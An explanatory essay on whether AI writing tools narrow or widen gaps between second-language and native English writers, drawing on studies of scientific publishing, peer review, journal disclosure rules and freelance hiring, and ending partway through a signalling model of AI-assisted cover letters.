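# Do AI writing tools reduce or deepen language inequality in education and work?

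## Why the language you write in matters, and what the tools change

A second language (L2) is any language a person learns after their first. Many people have little choice about using one. AILA (2025), the international association for applied linguistics, cites a UNESCO estimate that 40% of people worldwide lack access to education in a language they speak and understand fluently; in some low- and middle-income countries the share reaches 90%. Later, people usually need English to work in science and in much of international business.

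AI writing tools translate, correct, suggest or draft text. The newest ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can turn a non-native speaker's rough paragraph into fluent English within seconds. Young people have taken them up quickly. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, from an international study of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

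People disagree about how AI writing tools affect inequality. By producing fluent text on demand, the tools could remove a handicap that has little to do with a person's ideas or competence. But they could also replace the practice through which people learn a language, leaving users dependent on software for something their competitors can do alone.

### What a second language costs

Some of the most detailed figures come from science. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental researchers of eight nationalities between June and October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The respondents also made relatively little use of machine translation (MT), software that translates text from one language into another. The figures are therefore a baseline for the burden of working in English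 as a non-native speaker before the current tools.

Among researchers who had published only one paper in English, those from countries with low average English proficiency (Bangladesh, Nepal and Japan) needed a median 91% more time than native speakers to read an English paper. Those from countries with moderate proficiency (Bolivia, Ukraine and Spain) needed 47% more. Reading alone could take a PhD student up to 19 extra working days a year. Writing a first draft took the low-proficiency group 30% longer and the moderate group 51% longer. Between 36% and 38% of the non-native speakers had had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

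These researchers estimated that they would have read or written the same paper in their first language faster than native English speakers did in English, so they are not simply slow workers. However, the answers are all self-reported, and the proficiency bands are based on nationality rather than language tests. The survey also missed anyone who had already left research because of English, so it may understate the disadvantage. Japanese respondents tended to pay professional editors, while researchers from lower-income countries used such services less, presumably because they could not afford them.

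In schools it is harder to isolate language, because pupils who speak another language at home often differ from their classmates in other ways. The OECD's *Immigrant background and student performance*, which uses test results from 2022, puts immigrant pupils 39 points behind others in reading on average. The gap shrinks to 25 points among pupils of similar socio-economic status, and to 9 among pupils who also match on whether they speak the test language at home. Home language therefore goes with about 16 points. For scale, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts a typical year's progress at around age 15 at 20 points. In mathematics the same adjustment for home language takes the gap from 15 points to 5, so the cost is not confined to subjects that are about language. (These are statistical adjustments. They do not prove that home language causes the difference.)

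Employers also infer a good deal about applicants from written mistakes. In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) had 445 recruiters in Flanders rate fictitious CVs with zero, two or five spelling errors. Two errors cut the stated chance of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and five cut it by 18.5. Recruiters' inferences about the applicant, above all lower mental ability, explained about half of the penalty. Economists call clean spelling a signal, meaning something an evaluator can see that stands in for something the evaluator can't. The applicants in the experiment were native Dutch speakers, so it measures the penalty for errors and not for being foreign. But people writing in a second language will tend to make more errors, and a recruiter who takes those errors for a lack of intelligence is more likely to be wrong than with a native speaker.

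Immigrants who speak the host country's language well earn 5 to 30% more than comparable immigrants who do not, but the two groups may also differ in ways that no dataset records. *Immigrant Integration in the United States* (Heller and Slungaard Mumma, 2023) avoids this problem by studying an oversubscribed programme of adult English classes in Massachusetts that chose its students by lottery. Over 4,700 people applied during the study period, and winners and losers differed only by chance. From two years after first applying, those who enrolled because they had won earned $2,400 a year more, a rise of 56%. Exploratory evidence suggests that better English accounts for the gain.

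That is a large gain from six hours of class a week, and it comes from a skill people have with them wherever they go. But places are scarce. In 2017 about 11,000 people were enrolled in such programmes in Massachusetts, and another 17,000 were on waiting lists. For many adults, the realistic alternative to using a writing tool is waiting for a class.

### Which part of the work each tool replaces

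Writing in a second language involves deciding what to say, putting it in order, finding the words and grammar, and checking the result. Different tools help with different steps.

With machine translation, the writer plans and composes in their first language, and the software produces the English. Correction tools, such as spelling and grammar checkers, replace the proofreader, but the writer must first produce an English sentence for them to correct. Suggestion tools offer the next few words or a smoother phrasing mid-sentence. They save the search for a word, but they can also influence what the writer goes on to say, since accepting an offered phrase is easier than finishing one's own. With full drafting, an LLM plans, words and checks a complete letter or essay. The user gives instructions and judges the output, which is difficult in a language one reads poorly.

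Hyland (2026) argues in *Writing in the AI era* that LLMs differ from older technology because a writer can adopt their text almost unchanged. Dictionaries and model texts help writers make choices but do not usually make the choices for them.

A modern chatbot does all of these jobs, so how people use it increasingly matters more than which product they choose. Claudia Taubenheim, a research-integrity consultant whose first language is German, recommends treating AI as a "second reader". She drafts in her own words, then asks for help with grammar and clarity. In a note at the end of the same article, she discloses that she used two AI tools to outline and write it, so the line between checking and drafting is evidently hard to keep to.

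### How people acquire a second language

Language acquisition is the lasting growth of a person's own ability in a language. Theories differ over what drives it, but four factors come up often.

Learners first need to read and hear a lot of language they can mostly follow. The linguist Stephen Krashen argued that this works best when the language is slightly above their current level. Another linguist, Merrill Swain, argued that learners must also produce sentences, because trying to do so shows them what they cannot yet say. It also leads them to notice the difference between their own sentences and correct ones. Finally, making an effort to recall a word helps learners remember it better than seeing it again does.

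Suppose Jana, a German speaker, wants to tell a client that she met him yesterday, and her instinct is to write "I have met him yesterday", which copies the German pattern. If she types the German sentence into a translator, she gets "I met him yesterday". She sees a correct sentence, but because she never made the mistake, she has no error to notice or remember. A grammar checker lets her make the mistake and then underlines it. Whether she learns anything depends on whether she thinks about the correction before she clicks "accept".

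A chatbot could help or hinder Jana's learning. If she asks it to improve the whole email, it changes the tense along with a dozen other things, and she will probably miss the correction. This is outsourcing, because the tool does the task from which she would have learned. If she instead asks it to point out errors without fixing them, explain the rule, and then quiz her on five similar sentences, it helps her acquire the language. She practises production, noticing and recall in a few minutes, without needing a teacher.

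The theory makes it sound more certain than it is that a learner loses much by having a tool write for her. Experiments on whether producing sentences leads learners to notice more and learn more grammar have given mixed results, so we can't assume she would have learned something from every sentence she skips. Some people also don't need the practice. A chemist who wants to publish her results may be right to use a tool for the English and spend the time on chemistry.

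Research on learners supports both possibilities. *Can generative AI really improve language learning?* summarises a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier results, that covers 51 studies and finds large positive effects on outcomes such as writing quality, vocabulary and speaking. But "writing quality" can mean assisted performance, scored with the tool open, or unassisted performance, scored with it closed, and only the second shows what the learner has acquired. In *Promoting revision in L2 writing*, Park and Ryoo (2026) worry that ordinary chatbots let learners skip the demanding parts of writing by generating complete texts, so they study feedback programs with teaching constraints built in. In *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed Taiwanese university students and found that sharing the work with AI both supported and constrained the students' engagement,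 depending on how they shared it.

AI tools may also deepen inequality among learners. Hyland points out that students with limited proficiency often struggle to interpret what the AI gives them. An explanation of English tenses, written in English, is most useful to someone who nearly understands them already. The same tool may therefore help stronger students learn but do little for weaker ones, unless a teacher steps in or the explanation comes in the student's own language.

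### Three gaps

"Does AI reduce language inequality?" is really several questions, and the answers can point in opposite directions.

| Gap between L2 writers and native speakers | Closing | Entrenching |
|---|---|---|
| In the text produced, with whatever tools each person has | L2 writers' texts come closer in quality to native speakers' texts | Native speakers gain as much from the tools or more, so the difference stays or grows |
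| In unassisted skill | L2 writers catch up over time when they write without the tool | L2 writers fall further behind, or stay behind where practice would have brought them closer |
| In reward: grades, hires, publications, pay | L2 writers get the same return as native speakers for equally good work or ability | Rewards stay apart although the texts have improved, or evaluators switch to something L2 writers still find harder |

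The text gap is the easiest to measure and the least informative alone. Hyland notes that L2 researchers have long regarded fluent text as a poor proxy for a learner's development, even before software could produce it. Skill takes longer to measure because it requires testing the same people without the tool, preferably months later. PISA's Foreign Language Assessment will provide an international benchmark for school pupils, with results scheduled for April 2027 (OECD, 2026).

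Reward depends partly on what evaluators count. In *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) went back to the 908 environmental researchers and compared those with similar years in research. Non-native English speakers had published fewer papers in English. When the count included papers in every language, the gap disappeared or even reversed among early- and mid-career researchers. This is a correlation, but it shows that a hiring committee could narrow the reward gap without any software by counting papers in every language.

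Evidence on the three gaps comes from nine areas: scientific publishing, job applications, customer support, language classrooms, homework in a Chinese county, tutoring in Nigeria, AI detectors, writing suggestions given to Indians and Americans, and access to the tools across countries and languages.

An AI tool can narrow the gap between two people's writing while the gap between what they can write without it widens. Suppose Claire, a native English speaker, scores 80 out of 100 on a writing test without help, and Tuan, who learned English at school, scores 50. With the same tool, Claire scores 85 and Tuan scores 80, so the gap falls from 30 points to 5. Both then use the tool for a year and retake the test without it, and their unaided gap has grown from 30 points to 35.

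The 35-point gap could have come about in several ways. Claire may have improved to 85 while Tuan stayed at 50, or Tuan may have slipped to 45 while Claire stayed at 80. Or Claire may have reached 90 and Tuan 55, so that he writes better English than before but is further behind her. The gap hurts Tuan if an employer ranks candidates against each other, but his own score matters more if there is a pass mark.

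Whether Tuan is better off depends on how often he can use the tool on occasions that affect his grades or pay. Suppose it is allowed on a share *p* of those occasions, all of equal weight, and the assisted gap stays at 5. His average disadvantage is then 5*p* + 35(1 − *p*), or 35 − 30*p*, which is smaller than the original 30 when *p* exceeds one-sixth. So in a desk job where he can use the tool for most of what he writes, Tuan is much better off than before, even though his own English has fallen further behind Claire's.

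The average is a poor guide when one occasion matters more than all the others. If entry to a profession depends on a supervised exam with a pass mark of 60, Tuan fails with a score of 45, 50 or 55, whatever he scores at his desk. *p* can also fall for reasons outside his control: the subscription gets more expensive, his employer bans the software over confidentiality, or his university moves essays back into the exam hall. At *p* = 0 he is 35 points behind Claire, 5 more than when he started. His loss may be greater than those 5 points, since a year of ordinary practice might have narrowed the original 30-point gap.

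## Scientific papers by authors who are not native English speakers

Few settings would suit Tuan better than scientific publishing, because researchers write papers at their desks, over weeks, with whatever software they like. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) classified the rules of 5,114 highly ranked journals and found that only 27 ban AI assistance outright. If writing tools can close a gap in reward anywhere, they should do so here, because a researcher's unassisted English matters mainly at conferences and interviews.

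Nobody keeps a register of scientists' first languages, so the large studies infer them from the country of an author's institution, the author's name, or both. Going by institution counts a Polish chemist in Boston as an English speaker, while going by name counts a chemist from California whose grandparents came from China as Asian, whatever language she grew up speaking. All the figures below on "non-English-speaking" authors contain such errors.

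### Who uses the tools

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, estimated AI use in 2,059,622 biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. They treated the introduction and discussion of each paper as a mixture of human and AI-written sentences, and worked out which proportions best fitted the words on the page. In papers from non-English-speaking countries, the estimated AI share rose from 3.8% to 19.3%. In papers from English-speaking countries it rose from 5.7% to 17.1%. (The starting figures should be close to zero, since hardly anyone had a chatbot when those papers were written. Some of what the method counts as AI is probably human prose that happens to resemble it.)

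After Liu and colleagues adjust for journal, subfield and text length, the AI share rose only about 2 percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones. The rise varied widely among non-English-speaking countries. It was 3.5 points in the Netherlands, which ranks first in the world for adults' English, and 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st. The two-group comparison probably also understates the role of language, because it counts the many non-native speakers who do research in the United States or Britain as English-speaking.

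Factors other than need also predict AI use. Researchers who had published on AI before 2023 increased their use more than others. Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, junior and less-cited researchers increased their use more than established ones, in both English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries. First authors usually write the draft, however, and in non-English-speaking countries, eminent and little-known first authors took up AI at nearly the same rate. We would expect this if they mainly wanted help with English, which a long publication record does not provide. But Liu and colleagues could not observe who wrote which part of a paper.

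### More papers

The best-known evidence on what researchers gain from AI writing tools comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

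To find out who was using an LLM, Kusumegi and colleagues took abstracts from before 2023 as a sample of human writing and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite them. Some words appeared much more often in the rewritten versions. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words fit that pattern closely enough, and an author as an adopter from the month of their first such abstract. They left out the core AI subfields, where output was growing quickly anyway.

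They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted the tool. This difference-in-differences design uses the non-adopters to estimate how adopters' output would have changed without the tool, assuming that the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in parallel.

| Archive | Rise in output, all adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
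|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% or 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The article's main text gives 43.0% for Asian authors in arXiv, but a figure caption gives 37.7% and applies the 43.0% to all authors with East Asian names, wherever they work. Both figures are well above 23.7%.

Suppose a biologist in Seoul posts two preprints a year and a biologist in Leeds posts three. If the bioRxiv gains applied to both and the tool caused all of them, the Seoul biologist would post 3.8 a year and the Leeds biologist 4.2. The gap between them would shrink from one preprint a year to 0.4.

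But the tool may not have caused all of the rise, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Researchers choose when to start using a chatbot, so someone with three finished analyses and no time to write them up has a good reason to start that month, and would probably have posted more papers soon anyway. The study's method of dating adoption adds to this bias. An author can be counted as an adopter only after posting a paper, so adoption tends to fall in a productive stretch, and prolific authors have more chances to be flagged by the detector. The detector also can't identify which co-author used the tool, and it misses people who rewrite the AI's text heavily.

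Classifying authors by name adds a further problem. Random misclassification would only make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one, but names and institutions are also linked to many things besides language, such as how strongly a university rewards publication counts. In bioRxiv alone, authors with Asian names at institutions in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia gained less than those in Asia by a statistically clear margin. This favours the language explanation, because local research systems can't easily account for the whole pattern. But some of those working in the four English-speaking countries grew up speaking English, so their gains aren't clean evidence about language either.

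Liu and colleagues find a much weaker link between AI use and output than Kusumegi and colleagues do. Their estimate for first authors implies that a 10-percentage-point rise in AI-written text is associated with about a quarter of an additional paper over two years. The link was somewhat stronger in non-English-speaking countries, so the output gap between researchers there and those in English-speaking countries was smaller among heavier AI users. Both studies find a positive link, but given Liu and colleagues' smaller estimate, an 89% gain is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

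The tools may also help with reading, which took researchers from low-proficiency countries much longer in the survey by Amano and colleagues. After adopting the tools, authors in the preprint study cited 11.9% more books and slightly newer work. Kusumegi and colleagues also examined the launch of an AI chat feature in Microsoft's search engine Bing in February 2023. After the launch, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened more books and less-cited papers than those who came through Google. These figures cover all users, so they don't show whether L2 readers gained more than others.

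### Convergence on American English

In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) measured whether scientific writing had become more like U.S. English, using 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country.

Filimonovic and colleagues used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to measure how similar each article was to purely American articles from the same field and year. SciBERT turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar wording and content get similar lists. The researchers compared each article with every American article in its group and averaged the results. Scores can range from 0 to 1, and the average was already 0.82, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.03.

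The researchers flagged an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one AI-typical word, such as "delve", whose use had at least quadrupled in the article's field since 2021. By 2024, flagged articles had moved closer to American writing than unflagged articles in the same journals, by 0.4% relative to 2022, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The shift was larger for teams from a single country than for international teams, and larger for countries whose languages are far from English.

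This is decent evidence of a real but small change. The flagged articles did not drift this way before ChatGPT. They also moved closer to American articles from 2021, so the result isn't just due to Americans and everyone else picking up the same chatbot phrases.

However, an embedding mixes style with subject matter. Similarity in the life sciences dropped in 2023, probably because researchers worldwide had stopped writing about Covid-19 rather than because their English had got worse. The comparison within journals reduces this problem but does not remove it. A stricter test also counts slightly against the finding. When the authors required two AI-typical words instead of one, which should identify AI-assisted papers more reliably, the convergence was smaller and did not appear until 2024.

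Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether convergence is good. It could be seen as widening access, because journals demanded this kind of English long before chatbots existed, and researchers who could afford editors paid them to supply it. A cheap tool extends the same service to researchers who could not. Without that help, their papers were more often sent back for revision or rejected, and seldom published in their own distinctive English.

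The argument for calling it a loss is that AI tools could make writing more uniform. LLMs learn mostly from English text, much of it American, so they steer a non-native speaker's draft towards American norms, according to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026). Human editors have different tastes and can ask what the author meant, whereas a handful of models apply similar preferences to millions of papers. One researcher interviewed for a study of peer review worried that less popular styles will disappear if non-native speakers all follow the AI's style.

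Making the wording more uniform damages the science if it removes a distinction that standard English lacks or a deliberate degree of caution, but hardly anyone will miss grammatical errors such as misplaced articles. An average similarity score can't separate these two kinds of loss. For abstracts, which are short and formulaic in any language, the gain in access seems more important to me than a loss of this size, but the same reasoning would not apply to a humanities essay.

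### Whether reviewers reward the better English

Researchers can post a preprint without anyone's approval, but journals and conferences select which papers to publish. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether polished prose still helps authors get published. They used sentence and word length to score the complexity of the writing in each preprint posted since 2023, then checked whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

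More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. This does not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse overall, and *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship.

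Kusumegi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Authors with little to report may well rely on AI most heavily. But the data are also consistent with reviewers recognising chatbot prose and marking it down regardless of the science, which would most hurt the researchers who most need AI.

Good prose is now a weaker sign of a paper's quality than it used to be. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely on an author's pedigree and institution instead. An unknown researcher in Dhaka who used AI to write fluent English would then gain little from it.

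Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, looked for such a shift in 76,453 ICLR reviews of 20,827 papers, from 2018 to 2024. ICLR reviewers do not officially know who wrote a paper. Lepp and Smith trained a model to label each sentence of a review as praise or criticism and to sort it by topic, such as novelty, accuracy or clarity. They assigned authors to countries by their earliest listed institution. One way they grouped the countries was by whether an American university would ask applicants from there for a score on the TOEFL, a standard test of English.

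They then tested whether papers with more authors from such countries got lower ratings and more complaints about clarity than papers with similar review comments on everything else. They call the remaining difference bias. Each cell in the table gives the estimates from before and after ChatGPT's release on a standardised scale, where zero means no difference.

| Share of authors from | Overall rating | Criticism of clarity | Praise of clarity |
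|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL-required countries | −0.042 to −0.026 | 0.022 to 0.011 | −0.018 to −0.008 |
| Asia | −0.038 to −0.015 | 0.026 to 0.005 | −0.029 to −0.018 |
| China | −0.031 to −0.003 | 0.021 to 0.007 | −0.031 to −0.027 |

Every gap shrank, and the rating gap for authors at Chinese institutions almost disappeared, although reviewers still praised their clarity less often. Lepp and Smith call the overall change muted because the error bars for the two periods overlap for most groups. That may understate the change, since requiring error bars not to overlap is a strict test. A direct comparison of the published estimates, treating the two periods as independent, shows that the fall in the rating gap for Asian institutions is also statistically significant. Only about a fifth of submissions after 2023 contained substantial AI text, so a large average change was unlikely.

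The complaints about clarity may not all reflect bias. Some of these papers may really have been harder to follow, and the method can't separate fair complaints from unfair ones. It also can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because the pool of authors was changing quickly and some reviewers had begun to write their reviews with AI.

Interviews with 14 conference participants, 13 of them non-native English speakers, suggest why some of the gap might persist. Several who had worked as reviewers said they used to take grammatical errors as a sign of a non-native author, and a non-native author as a sign of weaker science. Now they noticed words like "delve", guessed that a non-native speaker had used ChatGPT, and again assumed the science was weaker. One laughed uncomfortably when she realised that she distrusted both grammatical errors and signs of ChatGPT: "It's damned if you do! Damned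 if you don't!" Authors knew about this and edited their text so that it would not sound like a chatbot, which itself requires good English.

One interviewee also thought that reviewers would attribute typos in a paper from Princeton to haste, but the same typos in a paper from a university in a non-English-speaking country to poor English. Interviews with fourteen volunteers can't show how common such thinking is, but they show that it occurs, even among reviewers who write in a second language themselves. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp argued that treating LLMs as the solution requires authors to change while reviewers carry on as before.

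Kusumegi and colleagues suggest AI "reviewer agents" as one response to the large number of manuscripts. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how writing style affects such agents' reviews. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had an LLM rewrite each in several styles while keeping the content the same. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic English, both free of errors. In another pair, one version sounded more confident than the other. Six LLMs then reviewed the versions.

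Native-sounding style made little difference to the AI reviewers' scores, and the effect varied from model to model, while confident wording raised scores consistently. This offers L2 authors only limited reassurance, because the experiment changed style less than it changed confidence. The less confident versions contained about nine times as many hedges, such as "appears" or "may", as the originals, while the non-native versions differed only slightly in vocabulary. The experiment also left out grammatical errors, which are what the human reviewers said they noticed. It does identify a new risk, which is that AI reviewers may give careful writers lower scores for cautious wording, whether or not they are native speakers.

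### Declaring AI help

Most journals allow AI assistance if authors declare it. Of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined in January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required it. The wording of these policies varies. In its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), the American Association for Cancer Research asks authors who used AI to produce new text to disclose this in a sentence at the end of their conference abstract, and holds them responsible for checking everything.

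Few authors comply with journal rules on disclosing AI use. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements. The disclosure rate was rising, but they estimated that in early 2025 there were still about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its rules, which weakens this comparison because some rules may have been too recent to affect AI use.

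Authors disclose more when a submission form asks them directly. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals declared AI use (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts at 49 BMJ Group journals, and 87% of the authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). Even these rates look low. Price (2025) reports the cancer association's finding that 23% of the abstracts in manuscripts sent to its journals in 2024 probably contained AI text, and that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use (*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*).

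Some authors may not know the rules or may not think that polishing has to be declared. Others may fear the reaction, and the ICLR interviews give them reason to. An L2 author who has used a chatbot throughout a paper has more to declare than a native speaker who used it for one paragraph, so an honest declaration could revive the suspicion that the tool was supposed to remove. Enforcing the rule with detection software would be worse, since detectors are more likely to flag human writing by L2 authors than by native speakers.

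Filimonovic and colleagues suggest a short statement of which tool the authors used, for what, and who checked the result, along with instructions to reviewers to judge the science separately from declared language help. A few journals already collect declarations through the submission system or a cover letter, which would let editors withhold them from reviewers. That seems the better option for language editing, because the editor still learns how the authors used the tool, and reviewers aren't prompted to guess where the authors come from.

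### Money, contacts and fees

A researcher with perfect English still needs data, equipment, collaborators and journal editors who take her work seriously. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) builds on this point to argue that AI makes it easier to turn research into a publishable manuscript but does not provide funding, networks or reputation.

The article tests the idea by comparing communication and marketing, where wording and framing matter a great deal, with geometry and condensed matter physics, where they matter less. If AI removes a writing barrier, authors from poorer countries should advance more in the first pair. Their share of first authorships rose more there, by 3.67 percentage points in 2023 and 2.85 in 2024 relative to 2022. Their share of all authorships and of highly cited papers showed no gain that held up in both years. A second analysis counted articles by country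 in ten subfields and found no general shift towards poorer countries. Its central estimate was a fall of about 2%, with a margin of roughly 7 points either way, so a modest gain remains possible.

These results concern income more than language. The disadvantaged group includes India, where many academics have always worked in English, and excludes China, where AI use rose steeply. The results therefore don't contradict the gains that Kusumegi and colleagues found for authors in Asia. They suggest that making writing easier has not yet helped researchers much if their main problem is a lack of money.

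He and Bu found that AI use grew fastest in journals that make most of their articles free to read. Many of these journals charge authors to publish. A chatbot can do a language editor's work for a researcher in Nepal, but it doesn't reduce the publication fee.

ChatGPT may even weaken contact between researchers. One researcher told Lepp and Smith that before ChatGPT, senior students and the supervisor helped rewrite the text. Now they comment on the broad argument and leave the grammar and paraphrasing to the author. None of the interviewees said the tool had led to more collaboration across languages. Line-by-line correction from a colleague was also a way to learn academic English. These studies did not test how well researchers write without the tool after using it.

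## Job applications written with AI

An employer sorting job applications may have only a few lines about each person, whereas a journal reviewer has a whole paper to judge, so small flaws count for more. The Flemish recruiters marked candidates down for just two spelling errors. A tool that removes such errors should help people who apply in a second language, at least until employers stop drawing conclusions from error-free writing.

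### A correction tool for new freelancers

The largest test took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT, on an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers from around the world. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, randomly assigned 480,948 new users to one of two groups. One group wrote their profiles unaided. The other had software that underlined errors and suggested corrections, but could not draft anything. The profile serves as a résumé and averages about 70 words. Most people who began registering never finished, so the main results cover the 194,700 who ended up with an approved profile containing some text. (The tool did not affect how many people got that far.)

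Employers hired 3.09% of the unassisted group within their first month and 3.34% of the assisted group, a relative increase of 8%. Hired workers earned an average of $19.01 an hour in the assisted group and $17.25 in the unassisted group. Assisted workers had not asked for higher wages or applied for more jobs, and hardly anyone on the platform negotiates pay, so Wiles and colleagues think employers chose different, more expensive workers rather than paying the same workers more.

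Two explanations for why better writing gets people hired predict different effects from AI writing tools. On the signalling view, clean writing is evidence of ability or care, so a tool that lets anyone produce it should lead employers to hire worse workers and regret it. On the clarity view, errors mainly make it harder to see what an applicant can do, so removing them helps employers choose well.

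Wiles and colleagues favour the clarity view because employers seemed just as satisfied with assisted workers as with the others. Private ratings averaged 8.56 out of 10 for assisted workers and 8.63 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Communication ratings did not fall either, and employers rehired both groups equally often.

In the model of the clarity view, a good worker can prove her worth by writing a clear résumé, but the effort it takes is unrelated to how good she is at the job. This fits many second-language applicants. Tuan may be an excellent bookkeeper who needs three hours to write an English profile that Claire could write in twenty minutes. If AI makes writing easier, he can show what he can do. A bad bookkeeper has no such skill to show, and he loses a little because employers now have more reason to suspect anyone whose résumé is unclear.

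The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, however. If the tool increased the number of hires by 8%, only about one assisted hire in 14 owed the job to it. Even if those workers were rated a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would fall by 0.07 points, too little for the trial to detect. The researchers calculate that a gap of 2.4 points would be surprising, but the extra hires could still have been considerably worse than the others. For people who write for a living, where the signalling view is most plausible, the sample is too small to show much.

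The trial did not record first languages. Wiles and colleagues instead compared people who logged in from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia with those who logged in from anywhere else. Nearly a quarter of the workers in the sample were in India, so the second group includes many people with excellent English.

| Where the jobseeker logged in | Errors per 100 words, without and with the tool | Share hired in the first month, without and with the tool |
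|---|---|---|
| The four English-speaking countries | 4.0 and 3.9 | 5.14% and 5.52% |
| All other countries | 8.5 and 7.9 | 2.63% and 2.86% |

The tool narrowed the gap in errors by about an eighth but left the gap in hiring almost unchanged. With or without it, jobseekers in the four countries were about twice as likely to find work as those elsewhere. In relative terms, hiring rose by 7.35% in the four countries and 8.4% elsewhere, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. An MIT Sloan article about the study describes such help as especially useful for non-native speakers, but the trial shows this only for their writing, not for their job prospects.

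The tool was also modest by current standards, removing only about 5% of errors overall. A chatbot that removes nearly all of them might help L2 applicants more. But employers now have far more reason than they did in 2021 to suspect that software wrote a good profile.

### Why the advantage may shrink

Assisted and unassisted jobseekers in the trial were competing for the same work, so some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of other applicants, which the trial could not measure. Giving the tool to everyone who applies for a job would not create more openings.

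Employers will also adjust what they infer from a good application. In the economist Michael Spence's signalling theory, a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if strong candidates can produce it more easily. An experienced data analyst might write a convincing cover letter for an analyst's job in an hour, while someone who has never done the work would need a weekend and might give up. A good letter is decent evidence of experience when applicants write their own, but with a chatbot either person can produce one in a minute.

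Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this into a model with four ingredients:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The employer sees only one signal, the quality of the letter, and rewards applicants according to her best guess of their expertise. She knows whether AI is generally available but not how much it helped a particular applicant.

In the model, applicants' effort does not affect the accuracy of the employer's guess. Extra polish raises that guess by the same amount for everyone, so all applicants put in the same effort and the employer can subtract it. She can also subtract the average boost from AI, so AI affects accuracy only because it helps some applicants more than others. If ChatGPT improved every letter by the same amount, employers would be as accurate as before and no applicant would gain anything.

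The employer's average squared error is

(1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise. If ρ is 1, the letter reveals expertise perfectly and the error is zero. If ρ is 0, the letter is useless, and she can do no better than assume that every applicant is average.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Because expertise has a variance of 1, ρ² is the squared covariance of signal and expertise, divided by the variance of the signal.

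| Case | Covariance of signal and expertise | Variance of signal | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Covariance of 1 between boost and expertise | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 + 1 + (2 × 1) = 6 | 4/6 | 0.33 |

In the second case, some people are better at getting good letters out of a chatbot, and the employer can't tell them from people who are good at the job. In the third, experts get more out of the chatbot than non-experts do, so the two groups' letters differ more and the employer's error falls below its level without AI. With these variances, AI improves her accuracy once the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI passes about 0.62, a correlation of 0.44. If AI helps non-experts more, she becomes much less accurate. At a covariance of −1, she learns nothing from the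 letter and her error is 1.

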